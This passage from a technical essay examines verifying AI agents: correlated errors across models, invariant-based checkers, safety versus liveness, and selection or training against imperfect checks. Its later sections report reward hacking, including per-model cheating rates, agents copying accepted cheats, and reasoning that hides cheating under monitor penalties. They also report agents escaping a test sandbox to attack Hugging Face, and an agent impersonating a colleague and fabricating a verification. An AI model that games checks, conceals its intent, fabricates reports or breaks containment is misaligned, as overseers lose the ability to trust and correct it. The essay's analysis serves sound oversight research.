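The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs, and it is 0 only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose that no program fails on 98% of inputs, and that half of all programs fail on each of the remaining 2%. A typical program is wrong on 1% of inputs. Two programs are both wrong on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of inputs, even though neither programmer influenced the other. This is the same figure as in the example above, where half of the errors were shared.

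Voting can increase failures on the hardest inputs. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote of three programs fails on it about 65% of the time. In most realistic cases voting still helps, but less than engineers had hoped. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, five versions reduce failures roughly a hundredfold, but would reduce them more than 100,000-fold if the versions failed independently.

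Their model assumes that all the programmers come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller extended it to teams that deliberately use different methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* shows that using different methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure, since an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for theoretical physics that applies a similar idea. Separate language models review each step by deriving the result another way where they can, or by testing it on special cases. These reviewers can still miss a defect that was overlooked in the original derivation.

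### The same experiment with coding agents

Having many agents write the same program is now inexpensive. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification, using 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115.36 times expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through them has a radius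 of 13. A program with this fault would report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents.

Ron and colleagues found that majority voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 ways of choosing three of the 48 programs, the average fell from 387.44 failures for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures. No group of three failed more than 419 times, which is also the number of inputs on which programs in each language failed together. Voting therefore appears to have removed isolated faults but left the widely shared ones.

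### Do different models make different mistakes?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested which kinds of variety reduce the overlap. Twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt. On average, 88% of single solutions that had passed three basic tests were fully correct, compared with 90% for votes among three solutions and 91% for votes among five.

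Nogueira and colleagues then compared the gain from voting with what it would have been if failures were independent:

| What the three versions have in common | Share of the possible gain, if the same | Share of the possible gain, if varied |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models therefore helps most. Changing the prompt makes little difference, even when it asks for an unconventional solution. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right 98% of the time. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows, where a second derivation is often meant to catch errors.

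These were mostly small or older models, but larger ones have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a set of mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 5.2% of the problems, all 67 models were wrong, which is more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The estimate rests on only 17 problems. Whatever the exact rate, a vote cannot return a correct answer that none of the models gave.

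Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on multiple-choice questions, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

It isn't clear whether better models will make this problem larger or smaller. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. But in Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so anyone relying on agreement should measure the overlap on their own task.

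Gorbett and colleagues' results also suggest that choosing models from different developers is not enough. In one comparison, doing so reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that share didn't fall at all. A more accurate second model may help more than one that merely comes from a different developer.

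### Two correct calculations of the wrong number

Two derivations can look very different and still share the part that is wrong. Rovai (2026) describes this happening in his own work in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*. He was comparing two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit, CelesTrak and GCAT, to count the objects that one lists as still in orbit and the other lists as no longer in orbit. One program counted them from the source files. Another, using different technology, queried a graph of 2.3 million facts built from those files. Both arrived at 932, which Rovai published, but the later reference count was 220.

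Both programs imported the same list of GCAT status codes for objects that were gone, and treated every other code as meaning the object was still in orbit. But a GCAT code describes how one phase of an object's history ended. GCAT's record for the spacecraft Gemini 8 ends when it docked with another vehicle, while CelesTrak records its landing. Both records are correct, but the programs counted them as a contradiction. Docking and attachment accounted for 500 of the 932 cases.

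Rovai found the error by reading GCAT's documentation and looking at what the unexplained cases had in common. His first correction, 261, was also wrong, because it treated every explosion or collision as the end of an object. Many of these objects are still in orbit as debris, and GCAT keeps their later records in a file that the programs had never loaded.

He then tested whether language models would have done better. He gave three Claude models the faulty code and asked for a second way to compute the count. In some requests he asked for an independent check, in some he prohibited reusing code, and in some he included GCAT's definitions of the codes. Of the 75 programs the models wrote, 72 returned 932, including 29 of the 30 written with the definitions in the prompt. A comment in one of them described it as deriving the meaning of the codes straight from the documentation, but it still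 returned 932. Only one program would have exposed the error, by stopping and listing the codes it couldn't classify.

This was one task with models from one company, and the models were given the faulty code. They might have done better with only the question and the source files, as in VADE, where the second worker doesn't receive the first worker's results. But withholding the first answer wouldn't have helped with the file of later records, which none of the models received.

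Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested how much shared premises matter. One model turned the entry criteria for a clinical trial into a formal specification, another wrote a program to decide who qualifies, and a verifier checked whether the two matched. When both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, the specification and program matched at the first attempt in 50 of 52 documents. When each model read the text for itself, they matched in only 59.3%, even though GPT-4.1 mini did both jobs. Maji caused some of this disagreement by telling one to read the text literally and the other to infer what the doctors meant.

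The verifier also accepted one program that called the other model's specification and returned its answer instead of working out the criteria itself. Maji caught this by inspecting the code. A second derivation with access to the first one's result may copy it in the same way.

### Asking a different model to review the work

A reviewer looks for mistakes in finished work instead of doing the work again, which is cheaper but exposes the reviewer to the original reasoning. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers then looked for them in fresh sessions:

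- Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors.
- One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Of the errors that at least one of them found, both found 41%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The exact percentages are uncertain because a program decided which comments matched which planted errors, and Song didn't check its decisions by hand.

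Both members of the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. A document that neither reviewer objects to may still contain many mistakes.

### Which errors does re-derivation catch?

A second derivation is good at catching slips in execution, such as a misplaced decimal point, a skipped record or a bug in one program, because these tend to differ between attempts and make the results disagree. It tends to miss misreadings that both attempts share, either because both used the same source or because many people and models make the same mistake.

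In the refund example, a second agent would probably notice if the first proposed 400 euros instead of 40. But if the shop's software had recorded one payment twice, two agents that consulted the shop's records would agree on a refund that the customer isn't owed. An agent that used the payment company's records instead could disagree. Giving the second agent a different source of evidence is therefore more useful than giving it a different prompt. Anything both agents still share, such as a table of codes or the wording of the request, needs its own check against the original source.

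Disagreement, too, is weaker evidence on open-ended tasks, because two good answers may differ. Nogueira and colleagues excluded six problems that had several valid outputs, since it was hard to tell which solutions were correct. Most requests to agents also have several valid outputs. Suppose a user asks for a quiet hotel near the station, and five hotels would suit them equally well. Two faultless agents that each pick one of the five at random will agree only 20% of the time, so a checker that rejected every disagreement would reject 80% of these good bookings.

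A compiler validator can accept two programs that look different because it has a definition of equivalent behaviour. Nobody has such a definition for two holiday plans or two market reports, so a person or model must judge which differences matter. That person or model then becomes part of the trusted base.

Parts of an open-ended answer may have only one correct value. Two agents can write very different market reports from the same accounts, but last year's revenue should be the same in both. A checker can have a second agent rederive the figures, dates and quotations without expecting the rest of the report to match.

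## Do correct steps add up to a safe episode?

Actions that are each permitted can add up to a result that nobody permitted. Suppose a company lets an agent make any payment of up to 500 euros, and wants a project to cost no more than 2,000 euros. The agent makes five payments of 450 euros. Each one is within the limit, but together they come to 2,250 euros.

The checker can prevent this if it keeps track of the total. Write s for the amount spent so far and a for the next payment. The checker now allows the payment only if

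> a ≤ 500 and s + a ≤ 2,000.

After four payments, s is 1,800. The checker refuses a fifth payment of 450 euros but would still allow one of 200.

### Why the budget always holds

The condition s ≤ 2,000 is now an invariant. A proof by induction shows that it holds however many payments the agent tries to make:

- At the start, s is 0, which is within the budget.
- Suppose s is within the budget when the agent asks for a payment. If the checker allows the payment, the new total is s + a, which is at most 2,000. If the checker refuses, the total doesn't change.

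Pnueli and colleagues used the same kind of argument for the MUX program, but they had to prove that every step of the compiled loop preserves the invariant. Here the checker preserves the invariant by refusing any payment that would break it, so the proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses payments. The clauses in the travel agency's contract are also invariants of this kind.

The proof covers the recorded total, and real spending stays within the budget only if three conditions hold. First, the initial record must be accurate. If the company had already spent 300 euros when the record started at 0, real spending could reach 2,300 euros.

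Second, no payment may bypass the check. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a way to ensure this. Only one component has the credentials to make lasting changes, and it must get a signed acknowledgement from a recorder before each change. A leaked credential would break this guarantee, just as a copy of the family's card number would let the travel agent bypass the Airlock.

Third, the record has to stay correct. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a payment system that takes the amount from the seller's signed checkout, so an agent can't present a 200-dollar checkout as a 1-dollar purchase. Its ledger also rejects negative amounts, which could lower the recorded total without returning any money. The record matters for other rules too. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the value of checking agents' traces against formal rules depends as much on what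 the traces record as on what the rules can express.

A correct record can go out of date between the check and the payment. Suppose a team has spent 1,600 euros and two of its agents each ask to pay 300. If the checker handles both requests before either payment changes the total, it calculates 1,900 each time and allows both, which brings the total to 2,200. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this stale authorization. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, avoids it by checking the budget and reserving the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

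The induction also needs a checker that applies its rule correctly every time. This is easy for a sum but harder for a rule that takes judgement. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of an assistant that must not email personal data to unapproved recipients. Recognising personal data takes judgement, so the checker will sometimes be wrong, and small error rates add up over an episode. If each of 25 steps has an independent 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. Errors accumulate similarly in written work. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) tested four agents and found evidence against at most 2% of their claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim.

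### Safety and liveness

A budget is an example of what computer scientists call a *safety property*, which says that something bad never happens. A *liveness property* says that something good eventually happens, such as every customer who asks for a refund getting an answer. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact:

- If a run breaks a safety property, there is a point after which no continuation can repair it. Once an agent has spent 2,250 euros, the total has exceeded 2,000, whatever happens next.
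- A liveness property can still come true after any unfinished run. However long a customer has waited, the answer might come next.

Every property of single runs provably combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "confirm the customer's identity, then issue the refund" requires that no refund comes before the confirmation (safety) and that a refund eventually comes (liveness).

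Some monitors follow the steps of a single run and stop it before it breaks a rule. Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it has no information about the future or about other possible runs. For example, if an agent hasn't answered a customer yet, the monitor can't tell whether the agent ever will.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first state to the second, where it stops any attempt to send. The rule prevents leaks only if "send" includes every way of sending information, such as posting the contents of a file on a public web page.

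A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties by stopping the agent. "No customer waits more than 24 hours" is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but customers keep waiting after the agent stops.

A system that can hold actions back can enforce more rules. Ray considers the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A checker that must allow or block each payment immediately can't enforce this without blocking legitimate payments, because the confirmation might never come. But a system could keep the payment in an outbox until the agent produces the confirmation, then release both.

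### An agent that does nothing

The travel agent could do nothing for 30 days without breaking its contract, and any set of prohibitions can be obeyed the same way. Schneider's example is a rule that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. A seller who takes the money and then does nothing has obeyed this rule. The stronger rule, that payment guarantees service, is not a safety property.

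Omissions are easier to judge when the episode is over, so *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses different verdicts for unfinished and complete traces. A missing refund doesn't prove a failure while the agent is working, because the agent may still issue it. After the episode ends, a checker can test for the refund as an ordinary postcondition and report a failure if there isn't one. The check can't make the agent finish the task, but the user can withhold payment or give the task to someone else.

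A deadline helps in the same way, by turning "eventually" into a definite time to check. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) combines both kinds of property in one standard, which requires agents to reach the goal using only permitted actions.

### Rules that compare several runs

Some rules can't be checked one run at a time. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a property of a whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. One of their examples is a limit on a system's average response time over all its runs. A single slow response may be acceptable if the others are fast enough, so examining that response alone can't show whether the system meets the limit.

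Checking each episode on its own can also miss unequal treatment. Suppose an agent approves loans for 70 of 100 applicants from one district and 50 of 100 equally qualified applicants from another. Each refusal might be within the bank's discretion, and the difference appears only when someone compares many episodes. Even then, it could be partly due to chance. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes monitors that estimate such differences while an AI system makes its decisions, and give a range that contains the true value with high probability.

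As with the message about the employee's absence on Thursday, a leak of information can also be invisible in a single run. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give the example of an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose Tuesday and Thursday are both free. The assistant offers Tuesday if the user's Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday if it is a confidential interview. Both offers are true and permitted, but the choice between them depends on the secret. The rule against this compares two runs:

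> If the request and the free times are the same, the assistant must disclose the same information.

Breaking this rule takes two runs that differ, so a single run can't break it. A monitor that examines runs separately and never raises a false alarm must therefore accept every run, and it misses all leaks of this kind. Pandey and colleagues prove this for any such monitor, however capable. They also tested nine language models as judges on an example of this kind. The models almost always approved the individual actions, but flagged the problem when they received both runs together.

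Even comparing runs gives only statistical evidence of a leak, because a language model can answer differently each time for harmless reasons. A monitor could instead block all messages after the assistant reads why the user is busy, but this would also block harmless ones. The simplest protection is to give the assistant only the free times, as the Airlock never gives the travel agent the passport's contents. This wouldn't work if the assistant needed the reasons for its task, for example to decide which meeting to move.

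Translation validation can also miss violations of hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, and nothing determines which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. Suppose a compiler produces a version that always outputs the secret bit. The original allowed everything this version does, so this version is a refinement, and a validator that checks only for refinement would accept it. But anyone who receives the output learns the secret.

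### Does the whole trace need a certificate?

In *No Certificate, No Execution*, Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026) argue that high-stakes agents should need a certificate for a whole trace before acting on it. The agent proposes a trace, including its intended steps, its evidence and any approvals. A separate certifier then certifies the trace, rejects it or refers it to a stronger reviewer. If the agent's actual steps depart from the certified trace, the system must stop, undo the steps or ask for help before anything irreversible happens.

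Their main argument is that a series of actions can break a rule even when each action is permitted on its own. In one example, an agent is allowed to query a protected database up to five times within a certain period. Six queries in that period break the limit, though each would pass a check on its own. In another, a fund can place any order that raises its exposure to one industry by no more than 10 percentage points, but its total exposure to that industry must not exceed 20%. Three orders of 10 points each would take it from zero to 30%.

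An invariant handles both examples in the same way as the five payments. The checker counts the queries in the current period and refuses the sixth, or adds up the exposure and refuses the third order. To enforce a rule that approval must come before payment, the checker compares the proposed payment with a record of what someone approved. In principle, a checker could keep the entire trace so far and use it to judge the next action. Ray proves that checks before each action can enforce any safety property, as long as a program can always determine whether the trace so far is acceptable.

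Liu Yanglet and colleagues come close to this view themselves. They write that a certifier needs *proof memory*, the part of the history that its rules depend on, and compare this to including the relevant history in the state. Their examples therefore show that a checker needs memory, but they don't show that it must approve the whole trace at once.

One advantage of approving a whole plan is that it can keep an agent from starting something it won't be allowed to finish. Suppose the five payments of 450 euros are instalments on a machine that the seller delivers only after the last one. A checker with a running total allows the first four and refuses the fifth, so the company spends 1,800 euros and gets no machine. A certifier that saw the whole plan would reject it before the first payment. But agents usually decide as they go, so there may be no complete plan to certify. For long tasks,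 Liu Yanglet and colleagues suggest certifying the trace repeatedly, before each irreversible action, which is much closer to checking each action with a memory of the earlier ones than to approving a plan in advance.

Certified traces share some of the limits of monitors. A certificate that a plan is permitted doesn't show that the plan will succeed. Liu Yanglet and colleagues also define a policy as a set of permitted traces, so whether a trace is permitted doesn't depend on what happens in other runs. The calendar rule can't be written this way. Their position paper gives proofs and examples but doesn't test a working system.

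Pandey and colleagues' results suggest that giving a monitor memory is enough to catch most of the problems they studied. A monitor with enough information about a single run can catch seven of their eight classes of failure, although it also raises false alarms for one of the seven. In a live test, an agent went beyond what its user had consented to in 22 of 60 runs. A guard based on how the actions combined eliminated these failures, while one based only on the user's intent made no measurable difference.

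### Where long episodes go wrong

An episode can also fail without breaking any rule about combined actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A rule about permitted actions could have stopped the renaming, but waiting was not forbidden.

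Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions, and looked for the earliest error that led to each failure. In the runs where they could measure its position, this error typically came 18% of the way through. The most common errors were wrong decisions despite adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as reporting a lookup that never took place.

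In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 60 of these no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

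Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have detected each error and acted on it:

| Control | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A precise statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for ending runs that have stalled | 40% |
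| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Rules enforced on actions during the run | 32% |

Rules on actions come last in this table because most of the errors were false beliefs or bad plans, which can occur without a forbidden action. Restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have repeated it.

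These percentages are judgements about what might have worked, since Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with the controls in place. Claude made the judgements by following a written procedure, and no person has checked a sample of them. Its findings about where errors began have some outside support. People had already labelled 88 of the runs, and in 52 of those, Claude's answer was within one step of the step they considered decisive.

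The study also provides little evidence about harmful actions, because almost none of the runs could affect anything outside a test environment. Rules on actions might work better where agents can spend money or delete records. Since all the runs had failed, the results don't show how often an independent judge would interrupt an agent that was about to succeed.

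## What happens when agents are selected or trained to pass the check?

If a checker sometimes accepts wrong outputs, how far people can trust an accepted output depends on how often the agent is right and what it did to get the output accepted. If a user reruns an agent until something passes, or a developer trains it on the checker's verdicts, a growing share of the accepted outputs can be wrong.

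### How many accepted outputs are correct?

Suppose a share p of an agent's outputs is correct. The checker accepts all of these, along with a share f of the wrong ones. The accepted outputs then consist of p correct ones and (1 − p)f wrong ones, so the correct share among them is

> p / (p + (1 − p)f).

| Correct before the check (p) | f = 0 | f = 5% | f = 50% | f = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
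| 30% | 100% | 90% | 46% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 51% | 10% | 5% |

A checker with f = 5% catches 19 out of 20 wrong outputs. If the agent is right 30% of the time (p = 30%), about 90% of the outputs the checker accepts are correct. On harder tasks, where p is 5%, only 51% are. This share is independent of p only when f is 0, so the user of a sound checker can ignore who produced the output.

False rejects lower the correct share. If the checker accepts only a share t of the correct outputs, f / t replaces f in the formula. Rejecting half of the correct outputs therefore lowers the correct share as much as accepting twice as many wrong ones.

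### Trying again until something passes

After a rejection, a system can have the agent try again. With a sound checker this does no harm, so Trivet's model can send Lean as many failed proofs as time allows. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that retrying works much less well when the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, as ordinary software tests do.

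On any one task, every attempt has the same p and f. Retrying makes it more likely that some output passes, but the output that passes is no more likely to be correct. Across many tasks the correct share actually falls, because the hard tasks need the most attempts and have the lowest p. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks and f is 5%. On half of the tasks it is right 90% of the time, and on the other half 5% of the time. On average, the results are:

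| | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 47.5 | 2.6 | 49.9 |
| Retry until something passes | 75.4 | 24.6 | 0 |

Retrying produces 28 more correct results and 22 more wrong ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong result does. If a correct result is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c, using an accepted output pays on average only if

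> c < p / ((1 − p)f).

For the easy tasks the limit is 180, so almost any accepted output is worth using. For the hard ones it is about 1.05, so retrying them does net harm if an error is twice as bad as a success is good. The user may not know which tasks are hard, but a long run of rejections is a sign that a task is one of them.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on two collections of short programming problems. They used each collection's original tests as the checker and a larger set of hidden tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, mostly on problems with poor tests. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of retries, because GPT-4o was right more often than their accepted programs were. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts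 was often below 10 and sometimes 0, meaning that the user would do better not to use the model.

Current models are much better at problems of this size than the ones in the study, so p is higher and fewer accepted programs would be wrong. But the formula applies to any model, so the same difficulty arises on tasks that current models usually fail. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, and left open what happens when a model writes them.

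### Agents that exploit the checker

So far we have treated f as a fixed number, which is reasonable if wrong outputs are ordinary mistakes. But an agent can also look for wrong outputs that pass, which is called *reward hacking*. For example, a program can recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers without solving the problem. As more of an agent's wrong outputs are of this kind, f gets closer to 100%, where an acceptance gives no information.

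How often agents cheat varies enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a company that tests AI systems launched in December 2026, gives results for 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further figures from it:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
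| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

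These rates are shares of all runs rather than of wrong outputs, so they are not values of f. They also include cheating that violates a boundary without tampering with a test. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The deletion would have passed a check of free space, but a frame condition protecting other teams' files would have caught it.

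Even a low rate of cheating can matter when a system retries. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of its attempts at a task, independently each time, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. If the agent can't do the task without cheating, that cheat may be the only output that passes the check.

The rates also depend on the tasks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted an agent as cheating in its cybersecurity tests if it went outside the task's scope or broke the rules. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the results, gives attempted-cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. Some agents searched the internet for existing solutions, and others attacked systems that weren't targets or probed the testing software for answers. These models are older than the best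 performers in Gray Swan's table, but they come from the same two companies. AISI's figures are minimums, since the language model used to detect cheating may have missed some.

Agents have exploited checkers outside controlled conditions too. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

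### How one accepted cheat spreads

Agents that share their work can also share ways to cheat. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code, report the test, or break the instructions by writing code designed to pass it. Because the test rejects all correct code, any code that passes is wrong, however capable the agent is.

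Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In other experiments, they could open a record of their teammates' code that showed whether each entry had been accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently from the other models Vaid tested. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

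Catching cheats did not stop agents from cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one. A rejected cheat still shows agents how to pass the test, even though it no longer suggests that cheating is allowed. Removing such code from the record, or at least hiding it from other agents, might work better than marking it as rejected.

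Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. In the networks without warnings, the share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. All 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. Cheating did carry over in a different experiment, where agents got a new problem within the same conversation, and 70% of the agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record.

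An error rate measured on agents working alone can thus be far too low for the same agents in a team. Just describing the checker can also change how agents behave. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen an example of cheating, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test that honest work could not pass, so the rates would probably be lower on tasks where it can.

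### What training on the check does

Unlike retrying, training changes the model, making highly rated outputs more likely. If the ratings come from a checker that accepts some incorrect outputs, training rewards those along with the correct ones. This may also affect the model's behaviour beyond the outputs being checked. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

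Developers can look for cheating in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a language model that monitors this reasoning can detect cheating far more effectively than one that reads only actions and outputs. But according to Vaid's summary, when the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward to penalise cheating, and trained hard enough, the agents continued to cheat and wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

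Google later applied a similar penalty by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for cheating also affected the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

- Features of the solutions that are associated with cheating became 26% more common.
- Words related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning.
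- The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The last figure is a share of cheats, not of all runs. If the number of cheats rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. The number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80. Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating was becoming rarer.

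In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about cheating in the other run, though it is a single comparison.

Leaving the reasoning unpenalised may not be enough to keep it informative. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy experiments in which a model was penalised only when its final output mentioned that it had used a certain form of cheating. The model also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, even though the cheating was relevant to completing the task.

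### Is it safer to use a detector only for validation?

A developer with a detector for bad behaviour could train a model against it, or save it for deciding whether the finished model is acceptable. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott argues that training against the detector is "doomed" but validating with it is a good idea. He considers the two qualitatively different, though many people expect validation to have the same drawbacks as training in a milder form.

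Applying the formula for accepted outputs to finished models shows why. Suppose 30% of a developer's training runs produce an acceptable model, and the detector passes all of these and 5% of the others. A developer who discards every model that fails and starts from scratch ends up with an acceptable model about 90% of the time, regardless of the number of attempts. A developer who instead trains each failing model until it passes might only teach the bad ones to evade the detector. If so, f is 100%, and the chance that the final model is acceptable returns to 30%.

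That is the worst case. Training against the detector could also make the bad models better, raising p. The disagreement is largely about which effect is stronger. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce it, and points out that current models are fairly well behaved in some important ways. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a direct reply to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training already includes many such measures. The developer therefore has to choose which measures to train on and which to hold back, and those held back determine how well anyone can still evaluate the result.

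Google's accident and the work by Baker and colleagues show that training can hide bad behaviour, but not that it always does. To find out whether it has in a given case, a developer needs another detector that played no part in the training. That detector's mistakes must also differ from the first one's, which is hard to establish, as it was for two derivations of the same answer. One possible experiment is to train against one of several detectors and measure how much worse the others become at finding the remaining bad behaviour.

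The advantage of validation also depends on starting fresh after each failure. If the developer changes the training method each time the detector flags a model, and keeps whichever change avoids the flag, the detector's verdicts still shape the model. A check's verdicts also shape the behavior of agents that receive them as feedback. Caper and auto mode give an agent the reason a command was blocked, which helps an honest agent find an acceptable alternative but could also help an agent that is trying to evade the check.

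### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Holding some tests back makes it possible to measure cheating, but doesn't stop it. Stroebl and colleagues found the wrong programs only because they had kept the larger set of tests out of the selection. If they had used the original tests for both selection and scoring, every accepted program would have counted as correct. Gray Swan similarly keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. A private test loses some of its value each time a developer uses its results to decide which model to keep.

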